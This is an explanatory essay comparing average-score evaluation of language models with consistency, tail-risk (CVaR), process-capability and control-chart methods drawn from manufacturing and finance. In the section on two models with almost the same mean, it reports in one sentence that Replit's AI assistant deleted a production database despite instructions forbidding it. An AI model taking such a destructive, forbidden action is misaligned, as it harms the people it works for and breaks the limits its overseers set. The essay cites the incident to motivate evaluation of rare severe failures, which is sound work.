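# Output consistency or average quality as the target of AI alignment

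## Averages, spread and worst outputs

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems behave as their developers and users intend. For large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, much of that effort relies on scores. Developers collect judgements of which outputs are better, train a model to produce outputs that earn good judgements, and compare it with other models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. They nearly always base their decisions on an average score. Output consistency is another possible target. Its advocates want developers to examine how much quality varies between outputs, and how bad the worst outputs are, before they train or release a model. Manufacturers, banks and aviation regulators have worked this way for decades.

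When two models have nearly the same average score on the work a company needs done, the company would ordinarily deploy the one with the higher average, provided the gap is larger than chance would produce. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) shows how to check this with two fictional models, Galleon and Dreadnought. Galleon leads by 2.5 points on a mathematics test, while Dreadnought leads by about 3 points on a coding test and 2.7 on a multilingual one, so Dreadnought appears to win two tests out of three. Once Miller puts confidence intervals on the differences, only Galleon's lead in mathematics is statistically significant. This is good statistics for judging how precisely the averages are known, but it doesn't address whether the average is the right thing to compare.

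### Two models with almost the same mean

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. This process, called sampling, can produce different answers to the same prompt. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token, and raising the temperature makes less probable tokens more likely to be drawn. A model therefore has a distribution of possible answers to a given prompt.

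An output score is a number that measures how good one output is. It can come from a test (1 for correct, 0 for wrong), a human rater, or a second model acting as judge. A benchmark result is usually the mean of these scores.

Suppose Model A scores 70 on half of its outputs and 90 on the other half, while Model B scores 81 on 99% of its outputs and 0 on the remaining 1%. A zero represents a disaster like the one that *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes, in which Replit's AI assistant deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it. Model A's mean is 80 and Model B's is 0.99 × 81, or 80.19, so B would place slightly higher on a leaderboard that ranks models by mean score.

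A cautious buyer might next compare the spread of the scores. The variance is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean, and its square root, the standard deviation, expresses the spread on the original scale. Every output of model A lies 10 points from its mean of 80, which gives a variance of 100. Model B's ordinary outputs lie less than a point from its mean and contribute 0.65 to its variance, while its rare zeros lie 80 points away and contribute about 64.3, for a total of about 65. Model B therefore also does better on variance, and a buyer who distrusted averages and chose the model with less spread would still get the one that occasionally scores zero.

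Two features of the variance produce this result. It weights each squared distance from the mean by how often it occurs, so a terrible outcome adds little if it is rare enough. It also treats outputs above the mean the same as outputs equally far below it. Half of A's variance comes from the outputs that score 90, which are better than its average. The variance also doesn't take into account which outputs are acceptable. Factories use capability indices for this, which compare the spread with the distance to the limit beyond which a part is defective.

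A quantile gets closer to what the buyer wants. The 5% quantile is the lowest score that at least 5% of outputs fall at or below. B looks better by this measure too, with 81 to A's 70, because zeros make up only 1% of B's outputs and the 5% mark falls among its ordinary ones.

The lower tail is the worst-scoring small share of outputs, and conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average score within it. Over the worst 1% of outputs, A averages 70 and B averages 0. Over the worst 5%, one fifth of B's outputs score 0 and the rest score 81, so B averages 64.8, still below A's 70. Over the worst 10%, B averages 72.9, which is above A's 70.

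| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 80 | 80.19 |
| Variance | 100 | about 65 |
| 5% quantile | 70 | 81 |
| CVaR, worst 10% | 70 | 72.9 |
| CVaR, worst 5% | 70 | 64.8 |
| CVaR, worst 1% | 70 | 0 |
| Worst output | 70 | 0 |

The ranking flips at a share of about 7.4%. Anyone who uses CVaR therefore has to decide, on grounds other than statistics, how rare a failure must be before it stops mattering. Rabanser and colleagues avoid one version of this problem by leaving safety out of their overall reliability score, because an average would hide the danger of an agent much like B that is safe 99% of the time and catastrophic the other 1%.

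CVaR comes from finance. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, defined it for losses, where high numbers are bad. Value at risk at the 95% level is the lowest amount that the loss has a 95% chance of not exceeding, and CVaR is the expected loss beyond that amount. For scores, where high numbers are good, value at risk is the highest score that an output has a 95% chance of reaching, and CVaR is the expected score below it.

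Rockafellar and Uryasev assumed smooth distributions, but output scores often cluster at particular values. Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* (another name for CVaR), point out that most definitions of it agree for continuous distributions but may disagree for others. They differ widely for Model B, whose 5% quantile is 81. The average of all outputs at or below 81 is 80.19, the same as the overall mean, while the average of those strictly below 81 is 0. Only the average of exactly the worst twentieth of outputs, which is 64.8, answers the buyer's question.

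So many people expect low variance and a safe tail to go together because they do in normal (bell-shaped) distributions. Rockafellar and Uryasev show that, with normal losses, CVaR equals the mean plus a fixed multiple of the standard deviation, so among options with equal means, the one with the smallest variance also has the best tail. The multiple is about 2.67 for the worst 1%. An analyst who wrongly assumed that A and B were normally distributed would estimate their worst-1% averages at about 53 and 59 and prefer B, although the true averages are 70 for A and 0 for B.

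Real models can also have the same error rate but differ in how their errors are distributed by severity. In *ERRORQUAKE*, Wang (2026) put 10,000 factual queries to 21 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) and graded each error for severity from 0 to 4. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B both erred on 58.6% of queries. In the fitted upper tail, however, Ministral's errors become about 13 times rarer with each further point of severity, and DeepSeek's only about 4.5 times rarer. These slopes measure how quickly errors become rarer as severity rises, not how common severe errors are. Across the 21 models, the slope had a rank correlation of only 0.13 with a direct measure of the share of severe errors. The comparison is therefore good evidence that models with equal error rates can have different tails, but weaker evidence about which of the two a cautious buyer should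 avoid. The study also left out proprietary frontier models and reasoning models.

Another difficulty is that a sample large enough to compare models' means can be too small to compare their worst outputs. In *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026), two pairs of small models passed a test for equal means but failed one for equal averages over the worst tenth of outputs. The estimated differences in the tail were small, but the confidence intervals were too wide to rule out larger ones.

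### Variation within a prompt and between prompts

Model B's description leaves out where its zeros occur. Perhaps every prompt carries a 1% risk of one. Perhaps one prompt in a hundred produces a zero every time, and the rest never do. The mean, the variance and the CVaR are identical in both cases. A rule called the law of total variance separates them. Write Y for the score and X for the prompt:

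Var(Y) = E[Var(Y|X)] + Var(E[Y|X])

The term E[Var(Y|X)] is the variation within prompts, which is the variance of the scores over repeated answers to the same prompt, averaged over prompts. The term Var(E[Y|X]) is the variation between prompts, which is the variance of the prompts' mean scores. If every prompt carries the same 1% risk of failure, all of B's variance of about 65 lies within prompts, and a user who asks again will probably get a good answer. If one prompt in a hundred always fails, all of the variance lies between prompts, so asking again doesn't help and testers have to find the bad prompts.

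Lowering the temperature can shift variance from within questions to between them without improving the average score. Miller gives the example of a true/false test on which the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. With ordinary sampling, the variance within questions is 1/6 and the variance between them is 1/12. At temperature 0, the model always gives its more probable answer, so it always gets right the questions it used to get right more than half the time, and always gets the others wrong. The variance within questions falls to zero and the variance between them rises to 1/4, so the total stays at 1/4. The model now answers each question the same way every time, but its average score is still one half.

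Measurements show much the same trade-off. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) analysed millions of question-level results, separating variation between answers to the same question (prediction noise) from variation between questions (data noise). On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, prediction noise was larger at temperature 0.8 and data noise was larger at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same. At temperatures between 0.7 and 1, which are closer to normal use, prediction noise was usually larger. However, these figures describe differences between two models on the same questions, which cancels out any difficulty the models share. Someone using a single model gets no such cancellation, so variation between prompts will matter more to them than the figures suggest.

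The split also depends on what the score measures. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle, with ten wordings and 100 answers to each. For the originality of the ideas, wording accounted for 36% of the variance, the choice of model for 41% and repeated sampling for 11%. For the number of ideas, the shares were 4%, 51% and 34%. All ten prompts set the same task, so the variance between prompts reflects phrasing here, whereas on a benchmark it mostly reflects question difficulty.

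### Four things called consistency

Researchers use the word "consistency" for several of these quantities. *Consistency in Language Models* (Novikova, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) surveyed work from 2019 to 2025 and found no commonly agreed definition, and some of the definitions in use contradict each other. Deployment decisions require separate names for four meanings.

Consistency can mean that the same prompt always yields the same text. Its opposite is output diversity, the degree to which the outputs for one prompt differ in wording or meaning, whatever their quality. Even temperature 0 does not guarantee identical text. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the cause to the way servers group requests into batches. The size of the batch can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and because computers round as they add, a different order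 can give a slightly different total. Occasionally this changes which token scores highest. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, which users cannot see, so the result looks random to them. Variation in wording is not directly related to quality, since all of model B's good answers could be worded differently and still score 81.

Consistent quality means low quality variance, so output scores differ little, either between repeated answers to one prompt or between prompts. B is more consistent than A in this sense.

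Outcome consistency means that repeated runs of the same task either all succeed or all fail. It matters most for agents, which are models that carry out tasks through tools such as browsers and databases. In the measure that Rabanser and colleagues use, a task that fails in all five runs is perfectly consistent. In other measures, such as pass^k (the chance that all of k runs succeed), only successful runs raise the score.

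Consistency can also mean behaving the same way when a request is rephrased. An agent that handles "cancel my subscription" should also handle "end my plan", and Rabanser and colleagues test for this by comparing accuracy on paraphrased instructions with accuracy on the originals. In *CreditAudit*, Song, An and colleagues (2026) instead varied the system prompt, the standing instructions that a company places before the user's message. They ran models on three multiple-choice benchmarks under several harmless variants of the prompt and calculated the standard deviation of each model's average accuracy across the variants. The standard deviations ranged from 0.63 to 2.63 points and could differ considerably between models with similar means. They advise first ruling out models with a high standard deviation, then choosing the one with the highest mean from those that remain.

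That is sensible advice for a company that rewrites its system prompts often, but it gives no protection against model B. If B fails on 1% of questions under every variant, its standard deviation across variants is zero and it earns the top stability grade. Testing whether an average stays steady under rewording does not show whether a model avoids disasters, or vice versa.

### What preference training optimises

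Most chat models get their manners from preference optimization, which means training on judgements of which output is better. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, set it out in three steps. People compare pairs of outputs and mark the one they prefer. Developers then fit a reward model, a second network that assigns each output a number, so that preferred outputs tend to get higher numbers than rejected ones. Finally they adjust the language model by reinforcement learning, a method of trial and feedback, to maximise

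E[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where r(y) is the reward for output y, π is the model in training, π_ref is the model it started from, and β sets the weight of the KL term.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on the same comparisons as RLHF, but without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. For each pair, training raises the probability of the preferred output relative to the rejected one, measuring the change from the starting model's probabilities. DPO also uses the weight β. Under the simple assumptions that Slocum and colleagues analyse, DPO and RLHF share the same optimal model, so DPO is best thought of as a way to reach a similar model in fewer steps.

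The KL penalty discourages a model in training from moving away from the starting model. It grows as the model puts more probability on outputs that were unlikely under the starting model. Developers use it because a reward model is only an approximation, built from a limited set of comparisons, and unrestrained training would drift toward strange text that happens to earn high rewards. The penalty's weight, β, is typically between 0.01 and 0.1, which makes the penalty light. Slocum and colleagues split the penalty into a pull toward text that is likely under the starting model and a bonus for keeping outputs varied. They attribute mode collapse, the concentration of outputs on a few similar answers where many would do, to the way standard training ties these two parts together.

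The term E[r(y)] is a mean. If the reward equalled the output score and the KL penalty were the same for both models, this objective would favour model B over model A by 0.19 points, even counting B's zeros. *Beyond Expectations* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2025) argues that RLHF typically maximises average reward and does too little about rare, dangerous outputs. Its method lets developers require improvement at a chosen quantile of the reward. To address model B's zeros, they would have to choose the 1% quantile or lower, since its 5% quantile is already 81.

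## Process capability: spread measured against a specification

A mean, variance or quantile describes a model's outputs, but judging whether they are good enough also requires a standard. Manufacturers set this standard in advance as specification limits. The drawing for a shaft, for example, states the smallest and largest diameters that will fit the bearing, and any shaft outside these limits is a defect. Output scores need only a lower limit, because higher is better, and any output that scores below it is a defect.

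Process capability is the degree to which a process can keep its output within specified limits. *Process Capability Indices* (Baudin, 2023) measures it by yield, the probability that a finished unit is good. A factory estimates yield from the share of its units that are good. Suppose the users of models A and B need a score of at least 60. Model A never scores below 70, so its yield is 100%. Model B scores zero on 1% of its outputs, so its yield is 99%. Counting defects is enough to rank A first, which is the ranking a buyer who fears the zeros would want.

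Factories often can't estimate a defect rate by counting defects, because a good process makes too few of them. If 60 parts in a million are defective, an inspector who measures 100 parts will almost certainly find none. Capability indices avoid this problem. The inspector measures how far the parts lie from the limits, assumes the measurements follow a normal curve, and infers how many parts lie beyond the limits. Model B is an example of how that inference can go wrong.

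### The indices

The simplest index compares the width of the specification with the width of the process:

Cp = (USL − LSL) / 6σ

Here USL and LSL are the upper and lower specification limits and σ is the standard deviation. The 6 is there because 99.73% of a normal distribution lies within three standard deviations of its mean, a range 6σ wide. A normally distributed process with a Cp of 1 therefore has 99.73% of its output within the limits, provided its mean is midway between them.

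Often it doesn't, and Cpk allows for this by using the distance from the mean μ to the nearer limit:

Cpk = the smaller of (USL − μ) / 3σ and (μ − LSL) / 3σ

NIST's *What is Process Capability?*, a page in the US standards institute's engineering handbook, gives the example of a process with specification limits of 8 and 20, a mean of 16 and a standard deviation of 2. Its Cp is 1.0, but its Cpk is 0.67 because the mean is only two standard deviations from the upper limit. The "k" stands for *katayori*, Japanese for deviation or bias. Baudin traces the two indices to Japanese conference papers of 1956 and 1967, but could find little more about the papers.

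When there is only a lower limit, as with output scores, Cpk is (μ − LSL) / 3σ. Customers often require their suppliers to meet a minimum Cpk. The textbook chapter *Process capability* says this is usually 1.3, or 1.67 or more where health or safety is at stake.

Two engineers can get different values from the same measurements because there are two ways to calculate σ. Cpk uses the short-term standard deviation, which comes from small groups of parts made close together or from the differences between consecutive parts. Ppk uses the same formula with the standard deviation of all the measurements, which includes any drift between groups. *Practical Process Capability Indices Workflows* (Jiang and Yang, 2026) describes a common short-term method for single measurements, which averages the differences between consecutive measurements and divides by 1.128. Shuffling the data would change that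 result, and therefore Cpk, but not Ppk.

*The Role of Process Capability in Monitoring Product Quality* (Harianawala, Millili and colleagues, 2017) treats Cpk as the best performance a process could in theory achieve and Ppk as its actual performance. It advises drug companies to use Ppk until they have shown that the process is stable.

The choice between Cpk and Ppk matters for language models too. Suppose a developer treats repeated answers to the same prompt as a group. If B's zeros are equally likely on every prompt, Cpk and Ppk agree. If B instead always scores zero on one prompt in a hundred and 81 on the rest, Cpk is infinite and misses the failures, while Ppk is the same as before.

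### Defects per million and the 1.5-sigma shift

For a normally distributed process centred between its limits, NIST gives a defect rate of 0.27%, or 2,700 per million, at a Cp of 1.00. The rate falls to 64 per million at 1.33, 0.6 per million at 1.66 and 2 per billion at 2.00.

Six Sigma, the quality programme that Motorola began in the 1980s, is named after the last of these levels, at which six standard deviations fit between the mean and the nearest limit. The defect rate that people associate with Six Sigma, however, is 3.4 per million, about 1,700 times as high as 2 per billion. The larger figure comes from assuming that the mean will drift 1.5 standard deviations towards one limit over time, which leaves 4.5 standard deviations between the mean and that limit and lowers Cpk from 2.0 to 1.5.

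Some quality professionals dispute this allowance. An article in Quality Digest calls it "spurious" and rejects the claim that it makes up for an unpredictable process. The Pyzdek Institute, which teaches Six Sigma, calls it a "fudge factor" and wants to abolish it. But the institute concedes that customers probably get worse quality than capability studies predict, because companies take extreme care when they run those studies. Some allowance for drift is therefore sensible, but there is little reason to expect every process to drift by the same 1.5 standard deviations. A company with enough data can use Ppk, which includes any drift that occurred while the company collected the data.

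A more basic difficulty is that a rate of 3.4 per million is usually an extrapolation from the middle of a curve to its far end, where there are few or no measurements. Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Nonlinear Amplification of Finite-Sample Uncertainty in Capability-Based Decisions*, calculated that for a centred normal process, a 1% increase in σ raises the predicted defect rate by roughly z × r(z) percent. Here z is 3 × Cpk, the number of standard deviations between the mean and the limit, and r(z) is the height of the normal curve at z divided by the area beyond it. The increase is about 10% at a Cpk of 1, 17% at 1.33 and 37% at 2, so the predicted defect rate becomes less reliable as the process improves.

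An estimate of σ from 32 measurements, a common sample size in engineering, is typically off by about 12.7%. One part dimension in the study had a Cpk of 1.33 and a predicted defect rate of 33 per million. The predicted rate would rise to 211 per million if σ were 12.7% larger and fall to 2.3 per million if σ were 12.7% smaller.

Assuming the wrong shape for the curve can cause an even larger error. For another dimension, whose measurements were skewed, the normal curve predicted about 0.01 defects per million, while the best-fitting alternative predicted 295. The second figure is also extrapolated from 32 measurements and may be far off, but the gap shows how much the estimate depends on the choice of curve.

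### Models A and B against a limit of 60

Model A has a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 10, so its one-sided index is 20/30, or 0.667. Model B has a mean of 80.19 and a standard deviation of about 8.06, so its index is 20.19/24.18, or 0.835. Both fall far short of 1.33, but B does better. If the scores were normally distributed, these values would mean about 22,800 defects per million for A and 6,100 for B, but A actually has none and B has 10,000. Adding a specification limit doesn't solve the problem with variance, because the index still describes the outputs only by their mean and standard deviation, and B's zeros are too rare to change either very much.

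The Japanese engineer Genichi Taguchi disliked the all-or-nothing character of specification limits. A part just inside the limit works hardly any better than a part just outside it, and both are worse than a part that is exactly right. He proposed that loss should grow with the square of the distance from a target T. The average loss is then proportional to

σ² + (μ − T)²

which is the variance plus the squared distance of the mean from the target. Quality engineers build this sum into a further index, Cpm, which divides the width of the specification by six times its square root.

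If the target is a perfect score of 100, A's expected loss is 100 + 400, or 500. B's is about 65 + 392, or 457, so B is again the better model. Each of B's zeros adds a loss of 10,000, against 361 for an ordinary B output. But half of A's outputs score 70, with a loss of 900 each, and together they add more to the expected loss than B's rare zeros do. A would have the lower expected loss only if the loss from a zero were more than about 14,300. Taguchi's ordering may well be right for someone who is brainstorming and can throw a useless answer away. For someone whose database the model might delete, the loss from a zero is far greater than 10,000.

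Engineers have another index for data that don't follow a normal curve. It replaces the mean with the median and three standard deviations with a distance between percentiles:

(median − LSL) / (median − 0.135th percentile)

On a normal curve, the 0.135th percentile lies three standard deviations below the mean. For B the median is 81 and this percentile is 0, so the index is 21/81, or 0.26. A's median could be any number from 70 to 90. The conventional choice is the midpoint, 80, which gives 20/10, or 2. Even a median of 90 would give 1.5, so A's lead doesn't depend on the convention. NIST's slightly different formula divides by half the distance between the 0.135th and 99.865th percentiles, which raises B to 0.52 and leaves A at 2.

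| With a lower limit of 60 | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Yield | 100% | 99% |
| One-sided index | 0.667 | 0.835 |
| Defects per million, assuming a normal curve | about 22,800 | about 6,100 |
| Actual defects per million | 0 | 10,000 |
| Expected Taguchi loss, target 100 | 500 | about 457 |
| Percentile index | 2 | 0.26 |

The percentile index ranks A and B correctly here, but it doesn't measure how many outputs fail. It reaches 1 when the 0.135th percentile is at the limit, so a value of 1 or more means that at most about one output in 740 is defective. Below 1, a higher index can accompany more defects. If the users needed a score of 75 instead of 60, half of A's outputs and only 1% of B's would be defective, yet A's index would be 0.5 and B's 0.07. The index also isn't affected by failures rarer than about one in 740. If B produced a zero once in a thousand outputs, its 0.135th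 percentile would be 81, the same as its median, and the formula would divide by zero.

For a language model, it is usually better to report the yield and the severity of the defects than a capability index. Factories turned to indices because they measured few parts and rarely saw a defect, but a developer can often generate thousands of outputs and count the failures.

### What else changes with language models

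Many output scores are either 1 or 0. A model that is right 99% of the time then has a mean of 0.99 and a standard deviation of about 0.0995. With the lower limit at 0.5, its one-sided index is 1.64, which would satisfy most customers. On a normal curve, that index means less than one defect per million, but the model fails 10,000 times per million. Moving the limit to 0.9 lowers the index to 0.30, even though the same answers count as defects. For scores like these, the index gives no information beyond the error rate and can be misleading.

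Scores on a longer scale can mislead in the opposite direction. Baudin describes ceramic parts that vary so much after firing that the manufacturer has to sort them by size. If the parts in one size class are spread evenly between its limits, all of them are acceptable, but Cp is only 0.58. Likewise, a model whose scores were spread evenly over the acceptable range would look incapable even though it produced no defects.

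A second difficulty is that the judge varies as well as the model. When a human or a judge model gives the same answer different scores on different occasions, the variance of the scores includes the judge's errors. If a judge adds random errors to A's scores with a standard deviation of 10, unrelated to the quality of the answer, the variance doubles from 100 to 200 and A's one-sided index falls from 0.667 to 0.47, though the model hasn't changed.

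Manufacturers use gauge studies, in which several operators measure the same parts several times, to separate differences between parts from differences between operators and from instrument error. Developers can do the same by having several judges score a fixed set of answers repeatedly. Generating new answers each time would mix the model's variation with the variation in scoring.

Scale AI, a company that evaluates AI systems, found in its own tests that identical evaluations with judge models could give results that differed by 10–15% from one day to the next. It attributes this to changes that providers make to their models and the way they process requests in batches. With that much noise, an engineer can't detect a single 5% improvement. The company switched to a panel of three judges with differently worded but equivalent instructions, which cut the variance of the results by at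 least half. If the judges' errors were independent, averaging their scores would cut the judges' share of the variance by two thirds. But averaging doesn't remove an error that all three make. If every judge scores confident answers too highly, the average will also be too high, however closely the judges agree.

Judge errors matter even more for the worst outputs. A judge that mistakenly gives one good answer in a hundred a zero will make any model look like B. Another judge may give disastrous outputs a passing score of 81. Someone needs to read the lowest-scoring outputs and a sample of the passing ones before anyone relies on a yield or a percentile index.

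A third difficulty is setting the specification limit. The diameter of a shaft has to suit the bearing, but nothing comparable determines whether an answer that scores 59 is unacceptable. Some tasks have a natural limit, such as whether a program passes its tests. For advice or summaries, the acceptable score depends on the user, and a different judge or a new scoring guide can change the quality that a score of 60 represents. A company could show sample outputs to the people who will use them, ask which they would reject, and set the limit accordingly.

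Measuring an AI system's defect rate would also require deciding what counts as one unit. Six Sigma programmes often divide the number of defects by the number of opportunities for a defect, not by the number of products. If each answer contains twenty factual claims and a bad answer typically has one false claim, the defect rate per claim is about one-twentieth of the rate per answer.

Finally, a factory has considerable control over its raw materials, but a chatbot's users decide what to ask. If B fails only on certain prompts and those prompts become twice as common, its defect rate doubles without any change to the model. A capability figure therefore applies to a model on a particular mix of prompts. A company that expects the mix to change should record the yield for each type of prompt so that it can recalculate the overall yield.

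### Approval on small samples

Even where the indices suit the data, companies tend to treat an estimate as the true value, so a supplier with an estimated Cpk of 1.34 passes while one with 1.32 fails. According to iTeh Standards, a distributor of standards documents, the international standard on these indices encourages companies to report confidence intervals, but companies that apply a simple pass mark don't use them.

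In *Finite-Sample Decision Instability in Threshold-Based Process Capability Approval*, Jiang and Yang (2026) calculated how often such decisions go wrong. If a process's true Cpk is exactly 1.33, its chance of passing a threshold of 1.33 approaches one half as the sample grows, so collecting more data doesn't settle the decision. The same would be true of almost any threshold, and processes are rarely exactly at the threshold. The important thing in practice is how far the uncertainty extends on either side of it.

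For normal data, the standard error of an estimated Cpk is approximately

√(1/9 + Cpk²/2) / √n

where n is the sample size. At a Cpk of 1.33 and a sample of 32, this is about 0.18, and the paper's simulations give the same figure. When the true value lies within 0.05 of the threshold, the decision is wrong more than 30% of the time. Small samples also make Cpk look too high on average, but Baudin puts that error at only 2.6% for 30 measurements, so chance is much the bigger problem. NIST recommends at least 100 measurements for a capability study, which would bring the standard error down to about 0.1.

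To see how often this affects real decisions, Jiang and Yang took 880 dimensions of manufactured parts, each with 32 measurements, and drew 5,000 new samples from each set of measurements. For most dimensions, the decision never changed. But for 7.84% of the dimensions, more than 20% of the new samples reversed the decision, and for 4.77%, more than 30% did. Almost all the instability occurred near the threshold.

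One answer is to require a margin above 1.33. With 32 measurements, a company would have to require an estimate of about 1.62 to keep the chance of approving a process whose true capability is exactly 1.33 down to 5%. Jiang and Yang don't recommend this as a universal standard, because it would also reject many processes that are good enough. The margin shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so four times as many measurements would halve it.

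The right margin depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. *Risk-Calibrated Process Capability Approval with Finite Samples* (Jiang and Yang, 2026) describes a rule under which a company approves a process only if the probability that it falls below the threshold is at most 1/(1 + λ), where λ is the cost of a wrong approval divided by the cost of a wrong rejection. If the two cost the same, the margin disappears. If a wrong approval costs 20 times as much, the company can accept a risk of just under 5%. At that ratio, 40 of the 291 approvals for dimensions with roughly normal data became rejections.

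The estimated losses fell by 65%, but this is weak evidence for the rule because the calculation used the same estimated probabilities that were used to decide which processes to reject. The reasoning about losses from wrong decisions is sound without this figure. It also applies easily to releasing a language model, where a wrong approval may harm users and a wrong rejection mostly causes delay.

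Developers can collect larger samples than most factories, but ten thousand answers to the same fifty prompts still cover only fifty prompts. No margin of this kind would protect a buyer from model B, because a sample of 32 outputs has a 72% chance of containing no zeros. Every score is then 81, the standard deviation is zero and the estimated index is infinite. A single zero lowers the estimate to 0.43. The formula for the margin takes its standard error from the same sample, so it doesn't account for zeros that the sample missed.

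## Control charts: telling ordinary variation from a change

A yield or capability figure describes a model at the time someone measured it. After release, the developer may update the model, the company that deploys it may edit its prompts, and different people may start using it. A control chart helps the company notice when a change like this has affected quality. It plots a measure such as the daily failure rate over time, with limits calculated from the measure's past variation. *A Review of Artificial Intelligence Impacting Statistical Process Monitoring and Future Directions* (Chang and Ghafariasl, 2025) dates the method to 1924, when Walter Shewhart introduced it for an AT&T factory.

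Shewhart's charts separate two sources of variation. Common causes are part of the process and produce variation even when nothing has changed. For a language model, they include random sampling and the usual mix of easy and hard questions. A special cause is a change in the process, such as a faulty update.

Suppose 2% of a customer-service model's answers are failures, and the company grades 500 answers a day. It will find 10 failures on an average day, but by chance alone it will find 14 or more about once every seven or eight days. A manager who edits the prompt after each of these bad days is reacting to noise and may make the service worse. Reducing the usual 2% failure rate requires a better model or better instructions. When there is a special cause, the company should find out what changed and, if possible, undo it.

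### Control limits and specification limits

Control limits are calculated from the data, while specification limits depend on what users need. A daily failure count above the upper control limit is higher than chance can plausibly explain.

Engineers call a process stable, or "in control", when its points stay within the control limits and show no unusual pattern. A stable process can still be bad. For example, Model B would be in control as long as its share of zeros stayed at 1%.

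An unstable process may have a capability figure that looks good but predicts very little. If a service fails on 1% of answers in March and 3% in April, its yield over the two months is 98%, assuming equal traffic. That figure describes neither month and gives no reason to expect 98% in May. Engineers therefore chart a process first, remove the special causes they find, and then calculate its capability.

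### A chart for a 2% failure rate

Control limits usually lie three standard deviations above and below the mean, and a point outside them is an alarm. If the measurements follow a normal curve, a stable process produces an alarm 0.27% of the time. The average run length is the average number of points up to and including the first alarm. When points are independent, it equals 1 divided by the chance of an alarm at each point, so it is about 370 for this stable process. A good chart has a long average run length while the process is stable and a short one after a change.

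The usual chart for a failure rate is the p-chart, whose limits are

p ± 3√(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the usual failure rate and n is the number of answers graded each day. With p at 2% and n at 500, the standard deviation is 0.63 percentage points and the upper limit is about 3.9%, or 19.4 failures. The chart therefore gives an alarm at 20 failures. The lower limit is less than one failure, so only a day with no failures at all would indicate an improvement.

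Failure counts this small don't quite follow a normal curve. If the true rate is 2%, the exact chance of 20 or more failures in a day is 0.31%, or about one false alarm every 320 days.

If the failure rate rises to 3%, the chance of an alarm is 12% a day, and the average wait is a little over eight days. Just over half of such rises would trigger an alarm within six days, but about one in six would go undetected for more than two weeks. For a service that answers 100,000 questions a day, each day of delay means 1,000 extra failures. Grading 2,000 answers a day instead of 500 would cut the average wait to less than two days. A jump to 10% would almost certainly trigger an alarm on the first day, even with only 500 answers graded.

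These figures assume that every answer has the same independent chance of failing, but questions are harder on some days than others. If the underlying rate varied from day to day with a standard deviation of half a percentage point, the alarm at 20 failures would go off roughly every two months without any special cause. A company can avoid these false alarms by basing its limits on the variation it has observed between days. For predictable patterns, such as different users at weekends, *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (Feng, Phillips and colleagues, 2022) suggests charting the difference between each result and the result expected for that day.

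Dependence between days also weakens the guarantee against false alarms. Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Statistical process control via p-values*, prove that the average run length of a stable process is at least 1/α if the chance of a false alarm at each point is at most α, whatever happened at earlier points. If the points can depend on one another in any way, the guaranteed length is only about half that.

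### Detecting small changes sooner

A p-chart that uses only the three-sigma limits checks each day separately. It would give no alarm if the service had 15 failures a day for a week, although such a run is very unlikely at a 2% failure rate. The Western Electric rules of 1958 add alarms for suspicious patterns, such as eight points in a row on the same side of the centre line, but each extra rule produces more false alarms. If points are equally likely to fall above and below the line, the eight-in-a-row rule alone gives a false alarm every 255 points on average.

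A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart combines evidence from successive days. To detect a rise, it keeps a running total:

C_today = max(0, C_yesterday + x − μ − K)

Here x is today's number of failures, μ is the usual number, and K is an allowance that stops the total from growing through ordinary variation. K is usually half the size of the shift the company wants to detect quickly. Common settings are half a standard deviation for K and five standard deviations for the alarm limit. With these settings, the company in the example adds each day's failures to the total, subtracts about 11.6, and raises an alarm when the total exceeds about 15.7.

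At a failure rate of 2%, the total keeps falling back to zero. At 3%, it grows by 3.4 on an average day and crosses the limit after about five days, compared with eight for the p-chart. A rise to 2.5% would take roughly 15 days to detect with the CUSUM chart and 35 with the p-chart. The CUSUM chart is faster because random ups and downs partly cancel out in the total, while a lasting rise keeps adding to it.

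An exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) chart plots a running average in which older days count less and less:

z_today = λx + (1 − λ)z_yesterday

With λ at 0.2, today's result has a weight of 20% and yesterday's average has the other 80%. The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* compares average run lengths for single, normally distributed measurements:

| Shift in the mean, in standard deviations | Three-sigma chart | CUSUM | EWMA, λ = 0.2 |
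|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (false alarms) | 370 | 465 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 | 40 |
| 1 | 44 | 10.4 | 10.4 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.4 |

The three-sigma chart is faster than a CUSUM chart only for large shifts, so engineers often run the two together. After fixing a problem, they can also start the CUSUM total halfway to its alarm limit so that the chart signals sooner if the fix didn't work. According to the same chapter, this cuts the average time to detect a shift of one standard deviation from 10.4 points to 6.35, while the average time to a false alarm falls only from 465 to 430.

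### Failures too rare for a daily count

Suppose the company is worried about a severe failure that occurs once in 10,000 answers. At 500 graded answers a day, it will see one about every 20 days. The upper limit of the p-chart is 0.7 failures a day, so every failure triggers an alarm, even when the failure rate hasn't changed. Requiring two failures on the same day would reduce false alarms to about one every 830 days, but the chart would take 98 days on average to detect a tripling of the failure rate.

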